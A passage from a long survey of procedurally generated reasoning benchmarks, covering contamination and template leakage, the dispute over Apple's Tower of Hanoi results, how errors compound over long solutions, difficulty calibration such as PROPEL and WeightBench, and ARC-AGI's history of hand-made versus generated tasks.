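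Qwen's gain is also the hardest to interpret, because there is strong evidence that a Qwen2.5 model memorized much of MATH-500. Training on generated arithmetic could have taught the model mathematics, made it more likely to recall what it had memorized, or improved the format of its answers. A revised version of *REASONING GYM* adds evidence for the third explanation. Training raised Qwen's score on Big-Bench Hard, a mixed reasoning test, from 8.7% to 16.3%. Many of that test's questions are multiple choice, so guessing alone should score well above 8.7%. Something other than poor reasoning must therefore have caused many of the model's original answers to fail.

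Llama's small gain doesn't prove that the skills fail to transfer either, because the training recipe may not have suited the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) found that a recipe that worked well for a Qwen model brought only small gains for a Llama one. Llama's performance improved after the researchers trained it on medium problems before hard ones.

The evidence from RLVE is stronger. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 generators for testing and trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every model scored higher on the 50 held-out generators when it was trained on more generators. A single generator can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks rather than the number of problems. Cobbe and colleagues found that training on more levels of a game helped an agent with new levels of the same game, whereas RLVE shows some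 transfer to new kinds of task. But one team wrote all 400 generators, so some of the gain may come from shared habits of wording and answer format.

They next trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small NVIDIA model, on all 400 generators. Its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Further training on its original 136,000 problems added only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computing power. This comparison favors the generators, because the model had already stopped improving on the original problems. In a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained another model the same way on either their generators or DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. The model scored about 2 points higher when trained on the generators.

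TRON raised the average scores of three models on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues chose which abilities to train partly by surveying existing tests, including five of those ten. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the gains average 2.9 points on the five surveyed tests and 2.7 on the other five.

They also trained five specialist models, each on one type of problem. The mathematics specialist improved by 20.0 points on a set of mazes, but the published scores suggest that there were only 30 mazes, which makes the gain less impressive. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, it scored 1.9 points lower than before training. The specialist trained on patterns and logic puzzles improved by an average of only 0.15 points across the benchmarks, while the one trained on charts and diagrams improved by 2.0. Practice on puzzles such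 as Sudoku therefore transferred least on these tests.

### What a high score means after training

The argument for training on public generators is that it also improves models on other tasks. Training with RLVE and TRON improved models on tests that their generators did not produce. Reasoning Gym is also meant for training, so a developer who trains on it breaks no rule.

The case against using Reasoning Gym for both training and testing is that template leakage makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar problems. Training might raise a model's Reasoning Gym score from 50% to 80% but its score on an outside test by only a few points.

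Both cases can be right, because training on the library can be useful even if it makes the library less useful as a test. A developer can reasonably train on the library and report the gains on outside benchmarks. Comparing the trained model's score on the library with the score of a model that wasn't trained on it is misleading, even if every test question is new.

Training on a generator doesn't guarantee a high score. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the generator behind its own test of spatial puzzles, and accuracy rose only from 2.6% to 3.6%. The paper takes this as evidence that simple training can't overcome the test's difficulty. But a model that solves so few puzzles is rarely rewarded, so it has little to learn from. Training first on worked solutions, which the paper did not do, might have made the reinforcement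 learning much more effective.

### Private generators, withheld tasks and disclosure

Evaluators can respond by keeping generators private, withholding some kinds of task from training, or asking developers to disclose what they trained on. For comparison, the table's first row shows the simplest precaution, still using a public generator but choosing a new seed after the model is finished.

| Remedy | Prevents memorized instances? | Prevents practice on the template? | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
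|---|---|---|---|
| Public generator, new seed | Yes, if it has enough instances | No | Yes, once the evaluator publishes the seed and settings |
| Private generator | Yes, if it has enough instances | Mostly, unless the tasks resemble public ones | No, unless the evaluator later publishes the code |
| Withheld task families | Yes, for those tasks | Yes, for those tasks | Yes, but publishing the tasks lets others train on them |
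| Disclosure | No | No, but readers can allow for it | Yes, and more easily |

A private generator gives the best protection, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Publishing examples helps reveal them. One of Reasoning Gym's sample questions shows a grid and asks for a list of directions, then ends by asking for the length of the shortest path. The stored answer is "up right right", so the verifier would probably reject the answer "3". Users can find and fix such a mistake because the library is public, whereas it could lower scores for years in a private one.

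A private generator also becomes less secret as it is used. Evaluators usually have to send their questions to a company's servers to test its commercial models, and a company that kept the questions could work out the template from a handful of instances. Good generators also take a lot of work to write. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models to write them, but struggled to get clear questions, varied problems and reliable verifiers without human help, so they built all 400 generators by hand. Every evaluator with a private collection would have to repeat much of that work.

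RLVE withheld 50 of its 400 generators from training, which gave a clear test of transfer that other researchers can repeat because the code is public. But Zeng and colleagues trained their final models on all 400, so they had to test those models on outside benchmarks. Any other developer can also train on the 50 withheld generators, so a public set of withheld tasks is a valid test only for models whose developers agree not to train on it.

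The withheld tasks also have to differ enough from the rest. A model that has practiced 9 × 9 Sudoku will probably find 4 × 4 Sudoku familiar. Yang and colleagues checked their collection for generators with similar images and wording, which would catch such a pair. This kind of check could miss two problems that look different but have the same solution, like the MBPP exercise and its duplicate in Olmo's training data.

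Disclosure is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't make results harder to reproduce. It also makes them easier to explain, which is why *Apriel-Reasoner* started from a documented model. Disclosure is most useful when it's specific. *Nemotron 3 Super* says in one sentence that NVIDIA trained the model on Reasoning Gym, but doesn't list the tasks or settings. Outsiders can learn more from NVIDIA's training environments, most of which it has released. When a developer releases nothing, outsiders have to rely on what it tells them.

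Evaluators also have to choose between fresh problems and stable comparisons. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated benchmark of reasoning about conflicting arguments, tests every model on the same 1,440 instances, so scores are directly comparable. But if the file becomes public, a later model can train on it, as happened with ZebraLogic. An evaluator could instead generate a new set for each round of testing and retest some older models on it to check that the difficulty hasn't changed. That would take more computing time, and the evaluator still couldn't tell whether a model had trained on problems from the same template.

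## Tower of Hanoi and other scalable puzzles: calibrating difficulty

Models' scores usually fall when an evaluator raises a generator's difficulty setting, as they did on most of Reasoning Gym's hard settings. The interpretation depends on what the setting changes. A harder instance may need a longer answer, a deeper search or larger numbers, or it may have no solution. The best-known dispute over how to interpret these drops began in June 2025, when Apple researchers, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on large versions of simple puzzles.

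### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose puzzles for *The Illusion of Thinking* partly because they suspected contamination in the usual mathematics benchmarks. Each puzzle has a size N that they can raise.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
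| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for N = 3 with a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out long reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with up to 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the answer wrong. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Adding the solution method to the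 prompt did not help. They concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The puzzles offer little protection against memorization. A puzzle's size, along with the boat's size in River Crossing, fixes the starting position and the goal, so there is no seed to change. Every 8-disk Tower of Hanoi is therefore the same puzzle, and its solution is in many programming textbooks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that training data explains the difference, perhaps because larger crossings are rare on the web.

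### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, makes three main objections. The first is that models reach the token limit before they can write out the full solution. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek. That limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution (41,000 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (82,000). Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

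This can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues tested this suggestion in *Lost in Context* (2026) on six models with 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks. A panel of language models looked for failures in which the tested model broke off and cited a lack of capacity. These made up 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that Apple examined most closely, much better than it fits some others. But even those two might have made mistakes if they had continued instead of breaking off.

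In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so answer length does not fully explain the failures.

Lawsen's second objection is that some of the river crossings were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, yet Apple had scored models as failing these puzzles. Apple dropped them from the revised paper, describing the problem as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics, and argued that the finding still holds because models mostly failed from three pairs on. But not all reasoning models fail that early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, or even with 100 pairs and a boat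 for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The third objection concerns the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right about Tower of Hanoi, since writing a program to solve it is a standard programming exercise. But the method behind the list of moves is just as well known, so Apple's version of the test doesn't show whether a model can find a method either. An evaluator could learn more by changing the rules, asking for a program and running it on several sizes.

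### How small errors add up

As with the longer questions in GSM-Symbolic, small errors compound even when a model knows the method. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves N disks with probability

p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move | Solved at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
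| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost never | almost never | 3.8% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with 8 disks to under 2% with 12, even though it uses the same method throughout. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with 8 disks. Squaring that gives about 3% for 9 disks, or one success in about 30 attempts, so its reported collapse at 9 disks is close to what a constant error rate would produce.

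Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is about

ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 693 moves without a mistake. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of completing 6,931. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows a solution ten times as long, but that is only about three more disks. As a result, plotting success against the number of disks makes large differences in reliability look small.

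Shojaee and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that something deeper is wrong. First, errors come early. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 100, a tenth of the way through the solution. This is good evidence that these answers did not fail for lack of room, but occasional slips would produce the same pattern. At an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, however long the full solution is. Second, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the model always chose its most likely next token. That rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but the most likely token can also be wrong.

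A better way to isolate length is to keep the puzzle the same and vary how much of the solution the model must give. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) did this with 10 disks, asking for only the first c moves. They labeled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing the disk to move. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew.

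They found that a constant error rate fits such results poorly. In their account, small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold. One version of their formula is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right at some length. For an answer half as long, this formula gives 94%, compared with 71% under a constant error rate. For one twice as long, it gives 16% instead of 25%. Accumulating noise can therefore cause a steeper drop than independent slips, again without any change of method. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve.

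Sinha and colleagues separated planning from execution more completely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a series of words, and the models had to add each word's number to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If moving a disk were as easy as one of these additions, GPT-5's limit would be about 11 disks.

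These experiments also help explain Apple's finding that supplying the method doesn't help. For Tower of Hanoi, we would expect no benefit if the models already knew the method but failed to carry it out. Apple got the same result on Checker Jumping, but the method supplied there is a trial-and-error search that doesn't specify the right move. The model still has to do the search, so the result doesn't show that it failed to follow simple instructions.

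Whether unreliable execution counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on the definition of reasoning. Someone who needs 1,000 correct steps gets a wrong answer under any definition, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can work out a method learns little by adding disks.

### Results from 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine scalable puzzles and report that performance still collapses past some size in each. They argue that a model that truly reasons should decline gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But they also give the formula for how errors compound on Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt drop therefore can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

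*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) keeps the answer short and lengthens only the work needed to find it. The model receives the known parts of a randomly generated logic circuit and 32 examples of the circuit's behavior. It must name which three of the 12 inputs the next part uses. Each additional known part adds to the calculation, but the answer is always three numbers. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts, with and without the ability to run code.

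| Known parts | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, both models' accuracy fell almost to chance (1 in 220). With code they were nearly perfect, so they could work out what to calculate but couldn't carry out the long calculation in text. This result supports accepting programs more strongly than Lawsen's test does, because no model could have memorized the answer for a random circuit.

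Output limits remain a problem too. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that three leading models tested in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, solved none of 200 puzzles on each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50 very hard Sudokus, all of 50 hard Snowflake puzzles and 26% of 50 mazes. It hit its output limit on 14 of the 23 Sudokus it failed, so reporting only the 54% would hide that most of the failures were unfinished answers.

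### What a difficulty setting can change

The Apple dispute and earlier cases suggest four quantities that an evaluator should vary separately.

| What increases | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | More disks in Tower of Hanoi | Keep the disks and ask for 10, 100 or 1,000 moves |
| Depth of search | More steps to look ahead when finding a route | Compare problems with equally long answers but more dead ends |
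| Size of numbers | The new questions in GSM-Symbolic | Keep the steps and change only the numbers |
| Chance of a faulty instance | River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three | Run a solver on every instance first |

Tower of Hanoi mainly tests whether a model can handle long solutions, since a simple rule gives every move. In Blocks World, the number of possible moves also grows with the number of blocks. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats solution length and the number of available moves as separate limits on what a model can learn. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks and a Blocks World puzzle with eight blocks are therefore not comparable in difficulty.

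A larger puzzle can even be easier than a smaller one. In River Crossing, moving 100 pairs with a four-person boat is easier than moving five pairs with a three-person boat. With the larger boat, one pair can row back and forth, bringing over another pair each time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but almost no planning.

### Measuring difficulty instead of assuming it

A generator's own difficulty levels can be misleading, so evaluators can calibrate them by measuring how hard the instances are for actual solvers. The simplest measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It requires no theory of what makes a problem hard, but it depends on the solver. A level that GPT-5 solves half the time may be impossible for a small model.

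Human solving times give a scale that doesn't depend on any model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses them to measure the length of software tasks and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that this length had doubled about every seven months. But human times depend on the number of steps as well as their difficulty. A person who makes one move a second needs 17 minutes for 10 disks and about nine hours for 15, even though the later moves require no more thought than the earlier ones.

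Item response models, which testing agencies use for school exams, estimate the difficulty of problems and the ability of solvers together. In a common version, a solver of ability θ answers a problem of difficulty b correctly with probability P, where

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

Długosz and colleagues used a closely related statistical model for GSM-Symbolic, in which a term for each template measures how easy that template is. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of level 1 and 50% of level 2. The levels then differ by log 4, or about 1.4, in log-odds. A weaker model that solves 50% of level 1 should solve 20% of level 2. If it solves 45% instead, the levels don't measure a single kind of difficulty. Level 2 might require longer answers, which the strong model handles unusually badly. Evaluators can run this check on any generator once they have results from several models.

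### PROPEL: training a generator toward a solve rate

Calibration can also guide the generator. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROPEL, a method for training a language model to write problems for another model, the solver. PROPEL aims for problems that the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts, because the solver learns little through reinforcement learning from problems it always or never solves.

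Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's solve rate. A problem with a true solve rate of 50% is too easy for this target, but 36% of the time it will land in the target range by chance. More attempts would help, but one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes.

PROPEL therefore replaces most of the attempts with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Wolf and colleagues first generated a pool of problems, ran the solver on them and trained the probe to predict which fell in the target range. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, using the probe's score as the reward and penalizing invalid problems. Finally, they ran the solver on fresh problems to check the result.

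| Task and solver | In target range, before | In target range, after |
|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Software bugs in new projects, Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

On code puzzles for the 3B solver, training with the solver itself reached only 14.0%, despite using more than twice as many attempts. Part of PROPEL's gain there comes from writing more valid puzzles, whose share rose from 67% to 91%. If the reported doubling counts invalid puzzles as misses, the share of valid puzzles in the target range rose less, from about 15% to 22%.

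Training also made the generator's puzzles much less varied. Before training, the most common topic accounted for 32% of the code puzzles for the 3B solver. Afterward, 74% were about sorting and order. Rewarding the lower score of two probes reduced that share only to 69%, and it lowered the share of puzzles in the target difficulty range to 17.3%. A set of problems can therefore have the intended difficulty and still cover little of the skill being tested.

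PROPEL is a training method. If an evaluator borrowed it and used one model's failures to choose test problems, the test would also contain more of that model's particular weaknesses and unlucky attempts. The model would then look worse than an equally able one that played no part in the selection. Evaluators could avoid this by calibrating with several models and leaving them out of the final ranking.

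### WeightBench: exponential levels

A benchmark can also build in room for stronger models. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, test whether language models can read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks. A seed scrambles each network's internal layout without changing what the network does, so a model can't rely on remembered positions. The difficulty level L sets a quantity such as the number of layers to

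v(L) = v₀ × g^L.

In one task, the model must find neurons that can never become active. Level 1 requires tracing 3 layers and level 2 requires 9. Level 3 would require 27, but the benchmark currently stops at 24, so this setting has only three distinct values.

Difficulty levels that grow exponentially are meant to keep a test from becoming too easy, but they can also make it too coarse. If each layer carries the same independent chance of error, tripling the layers cubes the success rate. A model that solves 80% of level 1 would solve 51% of level 2 and about 17% of the 24-layer level. Whether real models follow this pattern is unknown, because Marasini and colleagues ran every model only at the default level, with a single seed.

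They checked whether the tasks can be solved. For 39 of the 42 tasks, a reference solution scored at least 0.5 out of 1 and clearly beat a simple baseline. However, only 21 of the reference solutions use the same information the tested model receives. For the rest, a solution exists, but the model may not have the information needed to find it.

WeightBench also deliberately mixes impossible tasks with difficult but possible ones, and gives credit for telling them apart. Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would earn, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. Apple gave no such credit on its impossible river crossings, so a model that correctly said there was no solution scored zero, the same as one that invented an illegal crossing.

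## ARC: hand-made tasks against generated ones

The remedies described so far are all attempts to improve the generator, through more templates, a second sampler or better-calibrated levels. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that no fixed generator can test how well a system copes with something new. He introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles mostly written by hand. It is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, the school science test. Entrants have since competed on ARC's hidden tasks, often after practicing on generated ones, so his argument can be checked against several years of results.

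### A grid task

An ARC task shows about three pairs of colored grids, each an input and its output, and then one more input. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output at the right size. In one task, the input contains several shapes and the output is the shape that appears most often. In another, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle, then bounces off. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colors, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

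Each task is meant to follow its own rule. A solver needs no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the concepts of objects, small numbers, symmetry, and inside and outside.

### Chollet's two objections to generators

Chollet starts from the point that a high score says little about a system's ability to learn unless we know how much help it had. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but a chess program may contain only its programmers' work. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by adding training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency, which he sums up schematically as the expected value of

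skill × generalization / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is its practice, and generalization is how much the test differs from anything the system or its developer has seen. A public generator lets developers produce as many practice tasks as they want, so the experience term can grow without limit.

Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation with the response stored for the nearest one. This takes almost no understanding, yet with enough entries the table can master any video game for which a program can generate endless situations. He concludes that a benchmark should "avoid tasks for which new data can be generated at will". He criticizes CoinRun because its new levels belong to the same game and developers have the program that makes them.

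The other objection is that the generating program is presumably simple, since its designer had to write it down, and that anyone who reconstructs it can solve every task it produces. This describes MuSR's murder rule well, but ZebraLogic less so, because its puzzles have no hidden rule. Such a generator can still test careful search, but not whether a model can discover an unfamiliar rule, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

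His argument therefore applies only to some generated tests. He calls skill at a fixed task a perfectly good measure when the system is meant only for that task.

The argument about practice also threatens hand-made tests, because other people can write generators for similar tasks. Suppose that test designers draw from K equally likely rules and a developer trains a model on n puzzles drawn the same way. The chance that the model has practiced the rule of a given hidden task is

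1 − (1 − 1/K)^n.

If there are K = 100,000 possible rules, a set of 100,000 practice puzzles has a 63% chance of including a given test rule. With 10 million possible rules, the chance falls to 1%, but 5 million practice puzzles would raise it to 39%. Nobody knows K for ARC, and real rules share parts, so practice on a similar rule may also help. Writing tasks by hand protects a test only while people can invent new rules faster than others can cover them with practice puzzles.

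### Generators for ARC

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents re-ARC, a set of generators for all 400 of ARC's public training tasks. Each generator samples properties such as grid size and the number and shapes of objects from wide ranges, and can produce at least 10,000 different examples. A separate verifier for each task works out the output from the input, and Hodel uses it to discard faulty examples. The verifiers also reproduce the original examples, with exceptions in 11 tasks. Hodel warns that a person may still be unable to solve an example that passes its verifier.

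The 400 generators can produce at least 4 million examples, but these follow only 400 rules, so the generators don't prevent template leakage. Hodel distinguishes between solving harder examples of a known task and solving a different task, and calls the second ability much more relevant.

Competitors also needed practice on other rules, and researchers gave them a set of 400,000 synthetic ARC-like tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the year's leading method, test-time training, relied heavily on extra data such as this set and re-ARC. The method first trains a model on many ARC-like tasks, then trains it again briefly on the solved pairs of each test task before it answers.

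The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has run the competitions since 2024. The table shows the best scores on the hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games.

| Year | Hidden test | Best score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | icecuber |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% | MindsAI |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% | MindsAI |
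| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | NVARC |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Fields Model |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Tufa Labs |

MindsAI trained its 2024 model partly on synthetic data, and NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, published the 103,000 synthetic puzzles it used for its 2025 entry. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, the threshold for the grand prize.

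It is hard to say how much of these scores the generated practice explains, because the competition reports don't give scores for the same systems without it. Practice was not enough in 2024, when no model that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11% without test-time training. Some tasks can also be solved without generated practice. CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random weights and trains only on the task it is solving, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 is much higher, but its system was also far larger and combined several methods.

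### Did the hidden tasks resist practice?

The hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were written by hand, but not all of them were novel, a weakness unrelated to synthetic data. In 2020, 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry, and all these entries used some form of brute force, trying out combinations of grid operations that programmers had written in advance. They relied on built-in knowledge, which is the other way Chollet says a system can gain skill.

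For the 2024 public leaderboard, ARC Prize tested systems on 400 published tasks and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it had never published but had sent to companies' servers during tests. Comparing a system's scores on the two sets is similar to measuring the public-fresh gap.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5 | 53.6 | 4.9 |
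| Ryan Greenblatt | 42 | 43 | −1 |
| o1-preview | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Six of the seven systems did better on the public tasks. Only the first gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it exceeds 10 points, the threshold at which the organizers consider a score overfit. But they suspect the sets differ in difficulty, so even that gap isn't clear evidence of memorization.

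*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) aimed to fix several of these problems. It kept the format but had fewer tasks that simple methods could solve. Many of the new tasks require several steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The organizers also made separate hidden sets of 120 tasks each, one for scoring during the competition and one for the final ranking.

By the end of 2025, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues thought that models were overfitting this version too. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they quote a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's files store colors as digits, and these are the right colors for 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. If the model had picked two different colors at random from the ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both.

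The line is convincing evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, but the model could have learned the color code from the public tasks and the many web pages about them. The line doesn't show that Gemini had seen hidden tasks, or that knowing the code helped it find any rules. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this familiarity raises scores or tell whether developers intended it.

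*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organizers' technical report on the next version, describes how a developer could practice for a hidden test without seeing it. A model writes new tasks in the public format and solves them, a verifier checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this over millions of tasks could cover the format so densely that few hidden tasks would still be new. The organizers believe something like this has happened to both earlier versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

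If so, Chollet's objection to generators turned out to apply to his own hand-made tasks, because developers supplied the generator. But real progress would also produce high scores on hidden tasks. The 2026 winners' systems run offline, so the final tasks didn't have to leave the organizers' control. A leak is therefore an unlikely explanation for the scores, but training on similar tasks remains possible.

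### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains the rules or the goal. An in-house studio built 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

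The score rewards learning quickly. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and a model needs a, the model earns about

(h / a)²,

with a cap for beating the human figure and more weight on later levels. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%. The organizers stop a model at five times the human number, so one that finished every level just within that limit would score only 4%. A score near zero can therefore hide some success.

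| Model | Date | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with the memory features.

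The low scores at launch were weaker evidence of shallow generalization than they looked, because they partly reflected how the organizers ran the test. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2, yet its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.40% on the games. The games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles don't. Scores depend heavily on the harness too, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without similar features and 99.9% with them.

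Developers can also build what they learn from public games into a harness. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 while working with three public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The organizers released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, and they keep public scores off the official leaderboard.

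Scores on hidden games didn't stay low for long either. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization, but not proof of human-level general intelligence. It doesn't say in its analysis whether Astra had trained on generated games of the same kind, which is a form of overfitting according to the technical report. The semi-private games had also passed through several companies' servers by then, so they could have leaked. The 72.56% score in the offline competition is better evidence against a leak, but a competitor could also have practiced on similar games.

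### What hand-made tasks cost

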